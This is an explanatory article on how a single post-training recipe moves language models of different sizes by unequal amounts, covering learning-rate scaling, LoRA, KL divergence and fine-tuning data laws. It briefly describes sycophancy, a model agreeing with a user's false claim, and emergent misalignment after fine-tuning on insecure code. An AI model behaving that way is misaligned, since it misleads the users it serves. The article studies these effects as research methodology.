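# Why the same post-training recipe affects models of different sizes unequally

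## What a post-training recipe fixes and what it leaves free

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Developers build it in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. In post-training, developers adjust the network so that it answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Several behaviours that safety researchers study depend at least partly on post-training, including sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong.

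A model's size is its number of parameters (or weights), the adjustable numbers inside the network. To find out whether a behaviour grows or shrinks with size, researchers often post-train models of several sizes with identical settings and compare the results. The written settings make up the *recipe*, and such a study has a *same-recipe design*. But identical settings do not change every model by the same amount.

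### From a pretrained model to an assistant

Suppose a user writes that Sydney is surely the capital of Australia and asks the model to confirm it. A sycophantic model would agree instead of correctly answering that the capital is Canberra.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model on demonstrations. A person writes the reply the model should give, here a polite correction, and training raises the probability the model assigns to each token of that reply, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Training does this by lowering the loss, which is the average of −ln(probability) over the reply's tokens. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations to build InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant based on the pretrained model GPT-3.

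A *reward model* is a second network that scores replies, so that training can continue on prompts for which nobody has written a demonstration. Some papers call it a preference model. OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt, and the reward model learned to give each reply a score r that fits the rankings. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which a labeller prefers reply A to reply B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If the Canberra reply scores 1.5 and the Sydney reply 0.5, the predicted preference for Canberra is about 73%.

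*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses that score to train the language model, now called the *policy*. The policy writes a reply to the Sydney prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring replies more probable. If the labellers liked agreement, the score may favour the wrong answer, and training will then push the policy towards it. A penalty weighted by β, the KL coefficient, discourages the policy from moving far from the *starting model*, which is the model before RLHF.

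*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without sampling replies during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived a loss that needs only pairs of replies, one that a labeller chose and one that the labeller rejected:

loss = −ln σ( β ln[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β ln[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] )

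Here π is the probability of a reply under the model in training, π₀ is its probability under the starting model, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Before the first update π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, for a model of any size. The loss then falls as Canberra gains probability relative to Sydney. The method took some time to become practical because, as Lambert recalls in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the community first had to find the right data and "surprisingly low learning rates".

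### The settings in a recipe

The table below lists the seven main settings for a reinforcement learning run. Its right-hand column gives the values that Ouyang and colleagues report for InstructGPT, which they trained at three sizes.

| Setting | What it governs | InstructGPT at 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The demonstrations and prompts in training | Same at all sizes |
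| Epochs | Passes over the data | 2 in the supervised stage before RL, at all sizes |
| Learning rate | The scale of each weight update | Supervised stage: 5×10⁻⁶, 1.04×10⁻⁵ and 2.45×10⁻⁶ |
| Batch size | Examples behind each update | Supervised stage: 32, 32 and 8; RL: 512 at all sizes |
| KL coefficient (β) | Weight of the penalty for leaving the starting model | 0.02 at all sizes |
| Number of steps | Length of the RL run | 256,000 sampled replies at all sizes |
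| Reward model | Source of the training score | One 6-billion-parameter model for all sizes |

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues searched for a learning rate at each model size and picked one with low losses, but they held β, the number of replies and the reward model constant. The middle model received the highest learning rate, so the chosen rates do not fall steadily with size. However, the search covered only five candidate values for the two smaller models and three for the largest.

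The settings also interact. In the supervised stage, the largest model made the same two passes over the data in batches a quarter as large, so it took four times as many steps. Using the same number of epochs therefore does not necessarily fix the number of steps. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, held both constant across their open models, using 5,400 training examples in batches of 128, which gives 43 steps in one epoch.

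A full list has more than seven entries. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists about twenty values for its PPO runs on a 13-billion-parameter model, including the sampling temperature (how random each reply is) and the share of the run spent warming up the learning rate. Its DPO recipe is shorter, with three epochs at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁷.

The recipe also determines which weights training can change. *Full fine-tuning* updates every weight. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and learns an addition to some of the network's weight matrices. Each addition is the product of two thin matrices, d × k and k × d, instead of a full d × d matrix, and k is called the rank. Schreiber and Goldstein used rank 32 for every model they trained, up to 671 billion parameters.

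The same rank setting adds proportionally fewer trainable weights to a wider network. In a network of width 4,096 (the width is the hidden size, which usually grows with the parameter count), a square weight matrix has about 16.8 million entries, and a rank-32 addition has 262,144 trainable entries, or 1.6% as many. At width 8,192 the share is 0.8%. A small set of trainable weights can alter a model's outputs a great deal, so halving the share does not necessarily halve the change in the model, and the size of that change has to be measured.

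### Training strength

*Training strength* here means how far a run moves a model from where it started. It does not appear in the recipe, but researchers can estimate it during or after the run in at least three ways.

The most general is *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which compares two probability distributions over the same set of outcomes. For a trained model P and a starting model Q it is

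KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) ln[ P(y)/Q(y) ]

where the sum runs over all possible replies y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability.

If only two replies to the Sydney prompt were possible, a starting model might give the correction 80% probability and the false confirmation 20%. If training brought the split to 50–50, the divergence would be 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) = −0.235 + 0.458, or 0.22 nats. If a larger model started at 95% and 5% and the same recipe also brought it to 50–50, its divergence would be 0.83 nats. The two trained models would test as equally sycophantic, but by this measure training would have moved the larger one nearly four times as far.

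A real model has too many possible replies to sum over, so researchers draw replies from the trained model and average the difference ln P(y) − ln Q(y), as Lambert explains. KL for a whole reply is the sum of the contributions from its tokens, so a shift of 0.01 nats per token becomes 3 nats over a reply of 300 tokens. Studies that report KL per token are therefore using a different scale from studies that report KL per reply. A model that learns to write longer replies can also have a larger total KL even if the change at each token is no larger.

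KL divergence also depends on the order of the two models. Swapping them in the first example, so that the average runs over the starting model's replies, gives 0.19 nats instead of 0.22, so KL divergence is not a true distance. The penalty in RLHF puts the trained model first. Lambert also describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal that put the starting model first. In those experiments, KL divergence on prompts from the new task predicted how much a model's performance on older tasks had dropped (R² = 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect fit). This is good evidence that KL divergence measures something consequential about a run, but weaker evidence about sycophancy or bias, which the experiments did not measure.

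Another way to estimate strength is to measure the reward gained, which is the average reward-model score of the trained policy's replies minus that of the starting model's. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against a single preference model. For much of training, the score rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain came with about four times the divergence. Where this relation holds, either measure can be used to estimate the other. But a reward score is meaningful only relative to the reward model that assigns it. When Bai and colleagues rescored their policies with a second preference model, which they had trained on the other half of the data, the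 two sets of scores agreed early in training but later drew apart.

For supervised fine-tuning, which may not involve a reward model, the natural measure is the fall in *held-out loss*, the loss on examples not used in training. It takes little compute, but it can be misleading. In a separate set of supervised runs, Ouyang and colleagues found that held-out loss stopped improving after one epoch, while further epochs kept raising both the reward-model score and human ratings. They trained those models for 16 epochs and selected the final ones by reward-model score.

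Training strength can differ even between two runs with the same recipe and model size. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned models on insecure code and looked for *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task produces harmful answers to unrelated questions. They ran each model twice with different random seeds. In one run of Qwen3-235B (235 billion parameters), the last checkpoint without significant misalignment came at step 24, when the model had learned 96.6% of the coding task. In the other run, which had the same written settings, it came at step 12, when the model had learned 75.1%.

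### Equal settings and equal change

When a researcher gives a small and a large model the same learning rate, data and β, training may still change one more than the other. Model size affects how far one update shifts the outputs and how much of the training data the model could already predict. A difference in behaviour between the finished models could therefore come from size itself, from unequal training strength, or from both.

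Using the same recipe on models of different sizes is similar to giving every patient the same dose of a drug regardless of body weight, which produces different concentrations in the blood. Unlike blood concentration, however, the strength of post-training has no single agreed unit, and the three readings above can conflict for the same run. The direction of the effect is also less predictable. A heavier body dilutes a drug, but a larger model may change more or less than a small one, depending on the setting.

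There are still decent reasons to hold settings equal. Ouyang and colleagues write that sharing one reward model across sizes made it easier to compare the effect of policy size. If every team tunes every model separately, the results become hard to compare. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists differences in fine-tuning configuration among the obstacles to comparing studies of emergent misalignment. A shared recipe removes one source of variation, but it cannot guarantee that the remaining variation is due to size.

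Published claims about size rely on such comparisons. Bai and colleagues report that RLHF lowered small models' average score on standard language tests given without worked examples, but raised it for their 13- and 52-billion-parameter models. They also report that the improvement on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, grew with size. Schreiber and Goldstein find a correlation of 0.67 between model size and emergent misalignment. Their recipe was not strictly the same for every model, because they set each learning rate by a scaling rule, but they kept LoRA rank, data, epochs and steps the same. The size of the effect in their runs depended heavily on when they measured it, because misalignment appeared late, after most of the task learning. At step 8 of about 40, their largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, still showed no significant misalignment, but by the end of training it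 showed the most of any open model they tested.

Sycophancy also depends partly on post-training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the pretrained models but present in every post-trained one. Deference to a claim inside the prompt was already present before post-training. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports that sycophantic feedback and sycophantic answers both increased during reinforcement learning of a 52-billion-parameter model, while repeating a user's mistake showed no clear trend. For the forms of sycophancy that post-training produces or strengthens, a comparison across sizes is partly a comparison of how much post-training changed each model.

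Recent studies still apply one configuration to several models, often without making any claim about size. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) uses the same default settings for models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters from three families. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) changes only the starting weights and the numerical precision across five models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. The size of the effect was expected to vary, since the models differed in capability and sycophancy before training, and the study looked only for a consistent direction. Using the same design to show that an effect grows with model size is harder, because it requires interpreting the differences in magnitude that this study set aside.

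## How one learning rate acts on models of different width

The learning rate (η) controls how far each weight moves in one update. If a narrow and a wide model get the same η, their individual weights move by about the same distance. But the wider model's outputs can change more, because each output sums the effects of more weights. In theory, the best learning rate should therefore fall as networks get wider. In sweeps of real fine-tuning runs, it mostly falls less than expected, and sometimes not at all.

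### How small steps add up across a layer

Post-training runs typically use the optimiser Adam or its variant AdamW. Plain gradient descent moves a weight by the learning rate η times its gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Adam divides the gradient by a running average of its recent size, so each weight moves by roughly η per step, whether its gradient is small or large.

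Take one output z of a layer of width d. The layer multiplies its d inputs by d weights and adds the results:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

The gradient for weight w_j is g·x_j, where g is the slope of the loss with respect to z. Adam moves w_j by about η against the sign of that gradient. When the same inputs pass through the layer again, the new part of weight j contributes −η · sign(g) · |x_j| to the output. All d contributions have the same sign, so none of them cancel, and the output changes by

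|Δz| ≈ η · d · (average of |x_j|)

If the average input has size 1 and η is 0.00001, one step changes the output by 0.010 at width 1,024 and by 0.051 at width 5,120. If the steps bore no relation to the inputs, most contributions would cancel and the change would grow only with the square root of the width, from about 0.0003 at width 1,024 to about 0.0007 at width 5,120.

These changes can be large even when the weights barely move. A layer with random weights usually has entries of typical size 1/√d, which keeps its output near 1 at any width. At width 5,120 a typical entry is 0.014. Twenty steps in the same direction move it by only 0.0002, or 1.4%, but they change the output by about 1, which is as large as the original output. At width 1,024 the same steps change the output by about 0.2.

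The contributions all add in the same direction only for the example that produced the gradient. On a different prompt, some of the inputs x_j have different signs, so some contributions cancel. The total still grows in proportion to width as long as the overlap between the two sets of inputs does not shrink in wider models. How closely real updates align with real inputs has to be measured, and it affects how quickly the best learning rate should fall as width increases.

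### The 1/width rule and its LoRA version

*Maximal-update parametrisation*, or μP, is a set of rules for pretraining networks of different widths. It scales the initial weights and the learning rates so that one step changes each layer's output by about the same amount at every width. For the large matrices inside a network trained with Adam, that means

η ∝ 1/d

A developer who finds that a learning rate of 0.00005 works best at width 1,024 would use 0.00005 × 1,024/5,120 = 0.00001 at width 5,120. These are the widths of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-32B, the smallest and largest standard (dense) models in Alibaba's open Qwen3 family. Papers on μP often report that the best learning rate stays constant across widths, meaning the rate before μP automatically applies the 1/d factor.

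Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, derive the same rule, η ∝ 1/d, for full fine-tuning. They look for the learning rate at which a layer's change neither vanishes nor explodes as the network gets wider. In the derivation, they replace Adam with the sign of the gradient, train only one layer, compute the loss on a single example and hold the number of steps fixed. The result describes the limit of very wide networks, and they note that lower-order effects can shift the best rate at realistic sizes.

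LoRA gives a different exponent. The addition it learns is (α/k)·BA, where k is the rank and α is a constant. Matrix A turns the layer's d inputs into k intermediate values, and matrix B turns those k values back into d outputs. In the standard setup A starts random and B starts at zero. The change then builds up in stages:

1. A step on A changes each intermediate value by about ηd, because d aligned contributions add up.
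2. A step on B moves its entries by η, and each output adds up k intermediate values, which gives about η · k · ηd.
3. The factor α/k cancels the k and leaves αη²d.

The learning rate η has to fall as 1/√d to keep αη²d constant. The best LoRA learning rate should therefore drop by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, between widths 1,024 and 5,120, and it should not depend on the rank.

Small changes in how LoRA is set up alter the rule for the best learning rate. If the software leaves out the division by k, the best rate should fall as 1/√(dk), so quadrupling the rank halves it. If B starts random, A starts at zero and the multiplier is constant, the rule is 1/d, as in full fine-tuning, and again does not depend on rank. The same reported setting, such as "LoRA at 0.0001", may therefore have quite different effects in two studies.

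Chen, Villar and Hayou checked the rank rules on models including Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trying learning rates a factor of two apart. With the standard setup, the best rates for different ranks were mostly within a factor of two of one another. Without the division by k, the best rate fell as the rank grew, roughly as predicted. But their main experiments vary the rank within each model, not the width within a model family, so they offer little evidence for the theory's predictions about model size.

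### A sweep from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the effect of size directly. They fine-tuned six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and three of Meta's Llama models, from 1 to 8 billion. Each run made one pass over 5,000 examples from one of four datasets. They planned to test every combination of five learning rates and four batch sizes for LoRA at rank 64, and of four learning rates and two batch sizes for full fine-tuning. Across nine models and four datasets, these 28 settings make 1,008 planned runs.

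The best learning rate for LoRA was 0.001 throughout the range. Using 0.001 everywhere, instead of picking the best rate for each model, dataset and batch size, raised validation loss by less than 0.01 nats. The best rate for full fine-tuning was about 0.00003.

They fitted a power law to the best learning rate, η ∝ (1/width)^p, where p = 1 is the μP rule and p = 0 means that width makes no difference. For full fine-tuning of Qwen3 they estimate p = 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.75. Over the fivefold range of widths, p = 0.27 lowers the best rate by a factor of 5^0.27, or about 1.5. The upper end of the interval would lower it by a factor of 3.3, compared with 5 under μP. For Llama the estimate is 0.00, with an interval from 0 to 0.97, but the three Llama models span only a twofold range of widths, so this interval excludes very little. The LoRA exponent was statistically indistinguishable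 from zero in both families.

The flat result is much stronger evidence against a fivefold drop in the best learning rate than against a twofold one, because neighbouring rates in the sweep were about a factor of three apart. The LoRA theory predicts only a 2.2-fold drop across the whole Qwen3 family, which could fall between two neighbouring rates. O'Neill and colleagues interpolated between the rates when they fitted the exponent, which helps, but the loss changes so little near its minimum that the best rate is hard to locate precisely.

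Models with the same width can also have very different parameter counts. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B both have a width of 5,120, so a rule based on width assigns them the same learning rate even though one has more than twice the parameters. The sweep includes a more extreme case, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30.5 billion parameters but a width of just 2,048, the same as Qwen3-1.7B. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3.3 billion of its parameters for each token. For this model, the LoRA rate of 0.001 was best in 13 of 16 combinations of dataset and batch size, and the full fine-tuning rate of 0.00003 was best in six of eight.

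Size mattered much more at the top of the learning-rate range. At a LoRA rate of 0.003, the larger models became unstable first. In 24 runs, all at this rate, the validation loss ended well above its lowest value. These runs were concentrated among Llama-3.2-3B and the Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters. Another 38 runs at 0.003 ended no better than the untrained baseline, including all 16 Llama-3.1-8B runs at that rate.

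O'Neill and colleagues attribute the instability to larger models having lower optimal learning rates, which puts 0.003 further above the optimum. This fits poorly with their main result, that the best LoRA rate does not change with size. Perhaps the optimum falls too little to detect with the spacing of the rates tested, or perhaps it stays the same while the highest safe rate falls. Either way, two models can share a best rate and still respond very differently to a rate three times higher.

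The schedule also affects how high the learning rate can be before it harms training, so two recipes with the same nominal rate but different schedules are not equivalent. The main sweep used cosine decay, which gradually lowers the rate, so a run at 0.003 only peaked at that rate. In a follow-up on Qwen3-8B, runs that held the rate at 0.003 throughout ended with a loss 1.7 to 5.0 nats above that of their best checkpoint. At 0.001, cosine decay beat a constant rate by an average of 0.045 nats.

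One reason for caution about these results is that the three authors work for Baseten, which sells model training and hosting and so has a commercial interest in simple defaults that transfer across models. The datasets come from Baseten's customers and are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the runs. The examples are unusually consistent because Baseten kept only outputs that passed an evaluation built with the customer, and the range of rates that work well might be narrower with noisier data. Finally, the authors chose the best rate by validation loss. Lower loss did go with better judged quality within one model, dataset and training method (rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88), but they did not select rates for their effect on behaviours such as sycophancy.

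### Different exponents for Llama and Qwen

The main earlier study, *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), swept learning rates over 14 Llama and Qwen models, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning on Tulu 3, a public instruction-following dataset. Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines, an AI company with its own fine-tuning service, Tinker, used these sweeps to fit a formula that depends on the model's width and family. O'Neill and colleagues wrongly describe the study as covering "a single scale".

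The blog post does not give the fitted exponents, but Thinking Machines' *Supervised Learning Hyperparameters*, a guide for Tinker users, does:

η = 0.00005 × M × (2,000/width)^P

M is 10 for LoRA and 1 for full fine-tuning. The exponent P is 0.0775 for Qwen and 0.781 for Llama. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has a width of 4,096, the formula gives a LoRA learning rate of 0.0005 × (2,000/4,096)^0.781 = 0.000286. Thinking Machines' *Sweep case study* lists this value as the software's default.

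The two exponents differ by a factor of ten. Between widths 1,024 and 5,120, which the table uses for both formulas, the Qwen formula lowers the learning rate by a factor of 1.13, or about 12%, while the Llama formula lowers it by a factor of 3.5.

| Basis | Training | Exponent | Factor by which the best rate falls, width 1,024 to 5,120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| μP and Chen, Villar and Hayou (theory) | Full | 1 | 5.0 |
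| Chen, Villar and Hayou (theory) | Standard LoRA | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Thinking Machines, Llama | Both | 0.781 | 3.5 |
| Thinking Machines, Qwen | Both | 0.0775 | 1.1 |
| O'Neill and colleagues, Llama | Full | 0.00 (0 to 0.97) | 1.0 (1.0 to 4.8) |
| O'Neill and colleagues, Qwen3 | Full | 0.27 (0 to 0.75) | 1.5 (1.0 to 3.3) |
| O'Neill and colleagues, both families | LoRA | About 0 | About 1 |

For full fine-tuning, the two sets of measurements are compatible because both Thinking Machines exponents lie inside the Baseten intervals. They disagree more about LoRA on Llama. Thinking Machines' exponent of 0.781 implies that the best learning rate drops 1.7-fold between Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, while Baseten found no drop. But neighbouring learning rates in the Baseten sweep differ by more than a factor of 1.7, so the data may conflict less than the exponents do.

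The recommended rates also differ. For Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA, Baseten's rate of 0.001 is 3.5 times Thinking Machines' 0.000286. Part of this gap may come from the schedule, because Thinking Machines held the rate constant while Baseten let it decay from a peak. Run length may also matter. Thinking Machines report preliminary evidence that the best LoRA rate is about 15 times the full fine-tuning rate in short runs, falling to 10 times in longer ones. In Baseten's runs, which lasted about 80 to 625 steps, the ratio was about 33.

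The best LoRA learning rate depends less on rank than on width. Thinking Machines found that it changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512. They explain this by writing BA as a sum of k simple terms, where k is the rank and each term has the same expected update at the first step. Dividing by k turns the sum into an average, so adding more terms does not change the expected update. With the standard setup, there is little reason to adjust the learning rate for rank in a study that uses rank 32 at every size, as Schreiber and Goldstein did.

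Thinking Machines' tools include different rules for adjusting the learning rate to model size. *tinker_cookbook.hyperparam_utils.get_full_finetune_lr_multiplier* scales the full fine-tuning rate by 1/√(parameter count), which lowers it about 7.3-fold from Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-32B, compared with 1.13-fold under the width formula. The Baseten results for Qwen3 support the smaller correction. The width formula has calibrated values only for the Llama and Qwen families, according to *tinker_cookbook.hyperparam_utils.get_lr*.

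All these fits come from supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning experiments on models with 8 billion parameters, Thinking Machines again found that LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. Chen, Villar and Hayou found, using Llama-3.1-8B, that rates either too high or too low sharply reduced the final reward, whereas in supervised fine-tuning a low rate mainly slowed learning. If reinforcement learning is more sensitive to the learning rate, using one rate for models of different widths could do more harm there, but experiments at one size cannot show how the best rate changes with width.

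### Why pretraining theory may not carry over

Theory and measurement disagree most visibly on the ratio of LoRA to full fine-tuning learning rates. Thinking Machines treated full-rank LoRA as comparable to full fine-tuning and derived a ratio of width/(2α), which for α = 32 is 16 at width 1,024 and 80 at width 5,120. The measured ratio was close to 10 for every base model. The scaling rules of Chen, Villar and Hayou also imply that the ratio should grow, in their case with the square root of width under the standard LoRA setup, but neither sweep showed such growth.

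One likely reason is that fine-tuning starts from weights somebody else has trained, whereas under μP a developer chooses the initial weights and learning rates together so that they scale consistently. Models of different sizes in one family may have been trained on different amounts of text or with different learning rates, so their weights and activations don't necessarily follow a simple pattern as width increases.

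The size of the inherited weights matters because of normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network. Doubling a whole weight matrix often leaves the model's output unchanged, because only the matrix's direction affects it. A step of fixed length changes the direction of a matrix with large weights less than that of one with small weights, just as moving the tip of a long stick by one centimetre changes its angle less than moving the tip of a short one.

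Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this turning directly in *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*. They rescaled the weights from before and after each step to length 1, and called the distance between the two the effective learning rate. They trained models from 22 to 707 million parameters to find the best rate at each size. In the larger models, the best nominal rate drifted above the power law fitted to the smaller runs, while the best effective rate stayed much closer to a power law. These runs started from random weights, so they are indirect evidence about fine-tuning. But if the nominal rate is unreliable even in these runs, it is probably no more reliable for models that begin with weights of different sizes.

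The best learning rate also depends on how much a model has to change over the whole of training, whereas the 1/width rule concerns how much one step changes an output. In pretraining, a network learns nearly everything from scratch. *Predictable Scale* (2025) fits the best pretraining rate as proportional to N^−0.713 × D^0.307, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. On the same data, a model ten times larger would need about one-fifth the rate. In the Baseten sweep, the best LoRA rate did not fall across a 53-fold range of sizes. Fine-tuning on 5,000 examples adjusts a model that can already write fluent text comparatively little, so even a wide model may not change enough for its larger steps to become harmful.

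The derivation's strongest assumption is that updates keep lining up with inputs. A fine-tuning run combines gradients from many examples, and some of those gradients cancel. If the cancellation were stronger in wider models, the output would grow more slowly than d, and the best learning rate would fall more slowly than 1/d. None of these explanations has decisive support, and several could be true at once.

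### A good rate at every size and an equal change at every size

If the Baseten result is exactly right, 0.001 is close to the best LoRA learning rate for every model from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. A researcher could then defend using 0.001 throughout, because no size would be badly trained. But that would not show that training had changed every size by the same amount, because the best rate is the one that gives the lowest loss on held-out examples, and this does not determine how much training changes a model.

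A small amount of algebra shows how the two can separate. For supervised fine-tuning, the average fall in loss on held-out examples equals

KL(data ‖ starting model) − KL(data ‖ trained model)

where "data" stands for the distribution that produced the replies. If training made the model match that distribution perfectly, the second term would vanish and the fall in loss would equal the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting one. Imagine that a small model's loss falls from 1.0 to 0.5 nats per token and a large model's from 0.7 to 0.5, each at its own best rate, and that both end up matching the data. Training has moved the small model by 0.5 nats per token on these prompts and the large one by 0.2. Neither rate is wrong. The large model simply started closer to the target.

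Real models do not match the data perfectly, and the loss on task examples doesn't measure how training changes behaviour on other prompts. O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned one model, Qwen3-8B, with AdamW and with Muon, an optimiser that adjusts whole weight matrices at once. The best validation losses differed by at most 0.012 nats and judged task quality was about the same, but the Muon models scored an average of 0.09 higher on a 0-to-1 scale on IFEval, a test of general instruction-following. Two runs can therefore look almost identical on the task but have different side effects. Sycophancy is usually a side effect, since few training sets target it.

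The flat region around the best learning rate makes this worse. Doubling the rate there may barely change the loss, but it lets the weights move up to twice as far in the same number of steps. A rule such as "within 0.01 nats of the best" can therefore accept runs that changed the model by quite different amounts.

A same-recipe design needs to measure how far one fixed learning rate moves each model size from its starting model, using KL divergence or weight change. The Baseten sweep reports loss and task quality by model size, and *LoRA Without Regret* chooses its rates by loss or reward, but neither reports this measurement. Tuning the rate separately for each size would not necessarily equalize the change, because each model could reach its lowest loss after a different amount of change.

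The indirect evidence is mixed. At 0.003, the larger models in the Baseten sweep broke down first, as one would expect if the same rate has a stronger effect on wider networks. In an older experiment, *P2 Law*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) took six Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, removed part of each network to reduce the computation needed to run it, and then trained all six at a rate of 0.00002. The loss fell faster in the smaller models, and the curve for Llama-3.1-8B was much flatter than those for the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models. However, the smaller models may have had more to recover after losing part of their networks, and a faster fall in loss does not show that the weights or outputs moved further overall. Still, at a moderate rate, how well a model already predicts its training data can matter more than its width.

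## What the same data and epochs teach models of different sizes

Larger models usually start with a lower loss on the training text, so the final loss alone does not show how much the data changed them. Most studies of fine-tuning data still report only the final loss.

### What pretraining is worth in examples

*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) measured the benefit of pretraining in units of data. It compared models pretrained on ordinary text and fine-tuned on Python code with models of the same size trained only on Python. The *effective data transferred*, D_T, is the extra Python that the Python-only model would have needed to reach the same loss. For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, D_T was about 1,000 times the size of the fine-tuning set.

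While fine-tuning data was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results over four orders of magnitude in model size:

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

Pretraining is worth D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β extra characters of fine-tuning data, where D_F is the size of the fine-tuning set in characters and N is the number of non-embedding parameters. For the step from text to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. With a million characters of Python, pretraining is therefore worth 104 million extra characters to a model with 10 million parameters and 250 million to a model with 100 million. A tenfold increase in model size multiplies D_T by 10^0.38, or 2.4, however much fine-tuning data there is. Because α is so small, it would take roughly 100 times as much Python to increase D_T by the same factor.

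The 2.4-fold difference comes from the factor N^β, which applies even when there is almost no fine-tuning data, so the formula does not show that the larger model learns 2.4 times as much from each example. Hernandez and colleagues estimated that for a model the size of GPT-3 fine-tuned on a single character of Python, pretraining would be equivalent to 370 million characters of fine-tuning data. With 300 characters, the estimate was only 2.8 times as large. They call the estimate speculative because it extrapolates far beyond the sizes and datasets they tested, but it suggests that much of a large model's advantage exists before fine-tuning starts.

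These experiments are five years old and covered one kind of transfer, with ordinary next-token training on code. The training settings came from earlier pretraining work. On the smallest datasets, training ended before the learning rate finished warming up, so the schedule may have affected the fit.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, fitted a law for the fine-tuning loss itself, using models from 1 to 16 billion parameters:

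L = A / (N^a × D^b) + E

Here D is the number of fine-tuning examples and E is a floor that neither size nor data can lower. The exponents depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Size exponent a, full fine-tuning | Data exponent b, full fine-tuning | a, LoRA | b, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.081 |
| English–Chinese translation | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.025 |
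| Multilingual summarisation | 0.24 | 0.087 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Under full fine-tuning, doubling the model's size lowered the loss as much as using 11 times as much data (2^(0.52/0.15)) for English–German translation, about 5 times as much for English–Chinese translation and about 7 times as much for summarisation.

Because this law multiplies the size and data terms, tripling the data removes the same *fraction* of the loss above the floor at every size, about 15% when b = 0.15. A small model 1.0 nats above the floor would improve by 0.15 nats, and a large one 0.5 nats above it would improve by 0.08. If the terms were added instead, both models would improve by the same number of nats. The evidence for equal fractions is decent but not overwhelming. On English–German, the multiplicative version predicted held-out results better on average when size and data varied (an error of 0.0048 against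 0.0079), but the additive version did marginally better for LoRA alone.

The study also has a same-recipe problem of its own, because Zhang and colleagues searched for the learning rate and batch size only on the 1-billion-parameter model and then used them at every size. Results from O'Neill and colleagues suggest how much this can matter. They fitted a similar curve to their six Qwen3 models and got size exponents of 0.40 to 0.51 for full fine-tuning at one fixed learning rate. When they refitted with the best rate for each model, the exponent dropped from 0.51 to 0.33 on one dataset and moved by at most 0.06 on the other three. The LoRA exponents did not change.

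### Tripling the data at three sizes

A more direct test is to add fresh examples at several model sizes and compare the gains, as O'Neill and colleagues did with Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They used LoRA with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of eight. Each run made one pass over 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 examples from one of two customer datasets, called "leasing" and "security".

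Tripling the examples lowered validation loss by about 20% on leasing and about 8% on security at all three model sizes. The size of the drop depended far more on the dataset than on the model. This roughly matches what the multiplicative law predicts, but the comparison is inexact because these percentages are of the whole loss, not just the part above a floor.

This is fairly reassuring for comparisons across sizes, because the relative gains of these three models would have looked much the same with 15,000 examples as with 5,000. But the largest model has only 3.5 times as many parameters as the smallest, whereas safety studies often compare models that differ by a factor of ten or a hundred. Tripling the examples at a fixed batch size also triples the number of steps, from 625 to 1,875, so the runs cannot separate the effect of new text from that of more updates.

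Equal percentages also conceal unequal amounts. The larger models started from a lower loss, so the same 20% was fewer nats for them.

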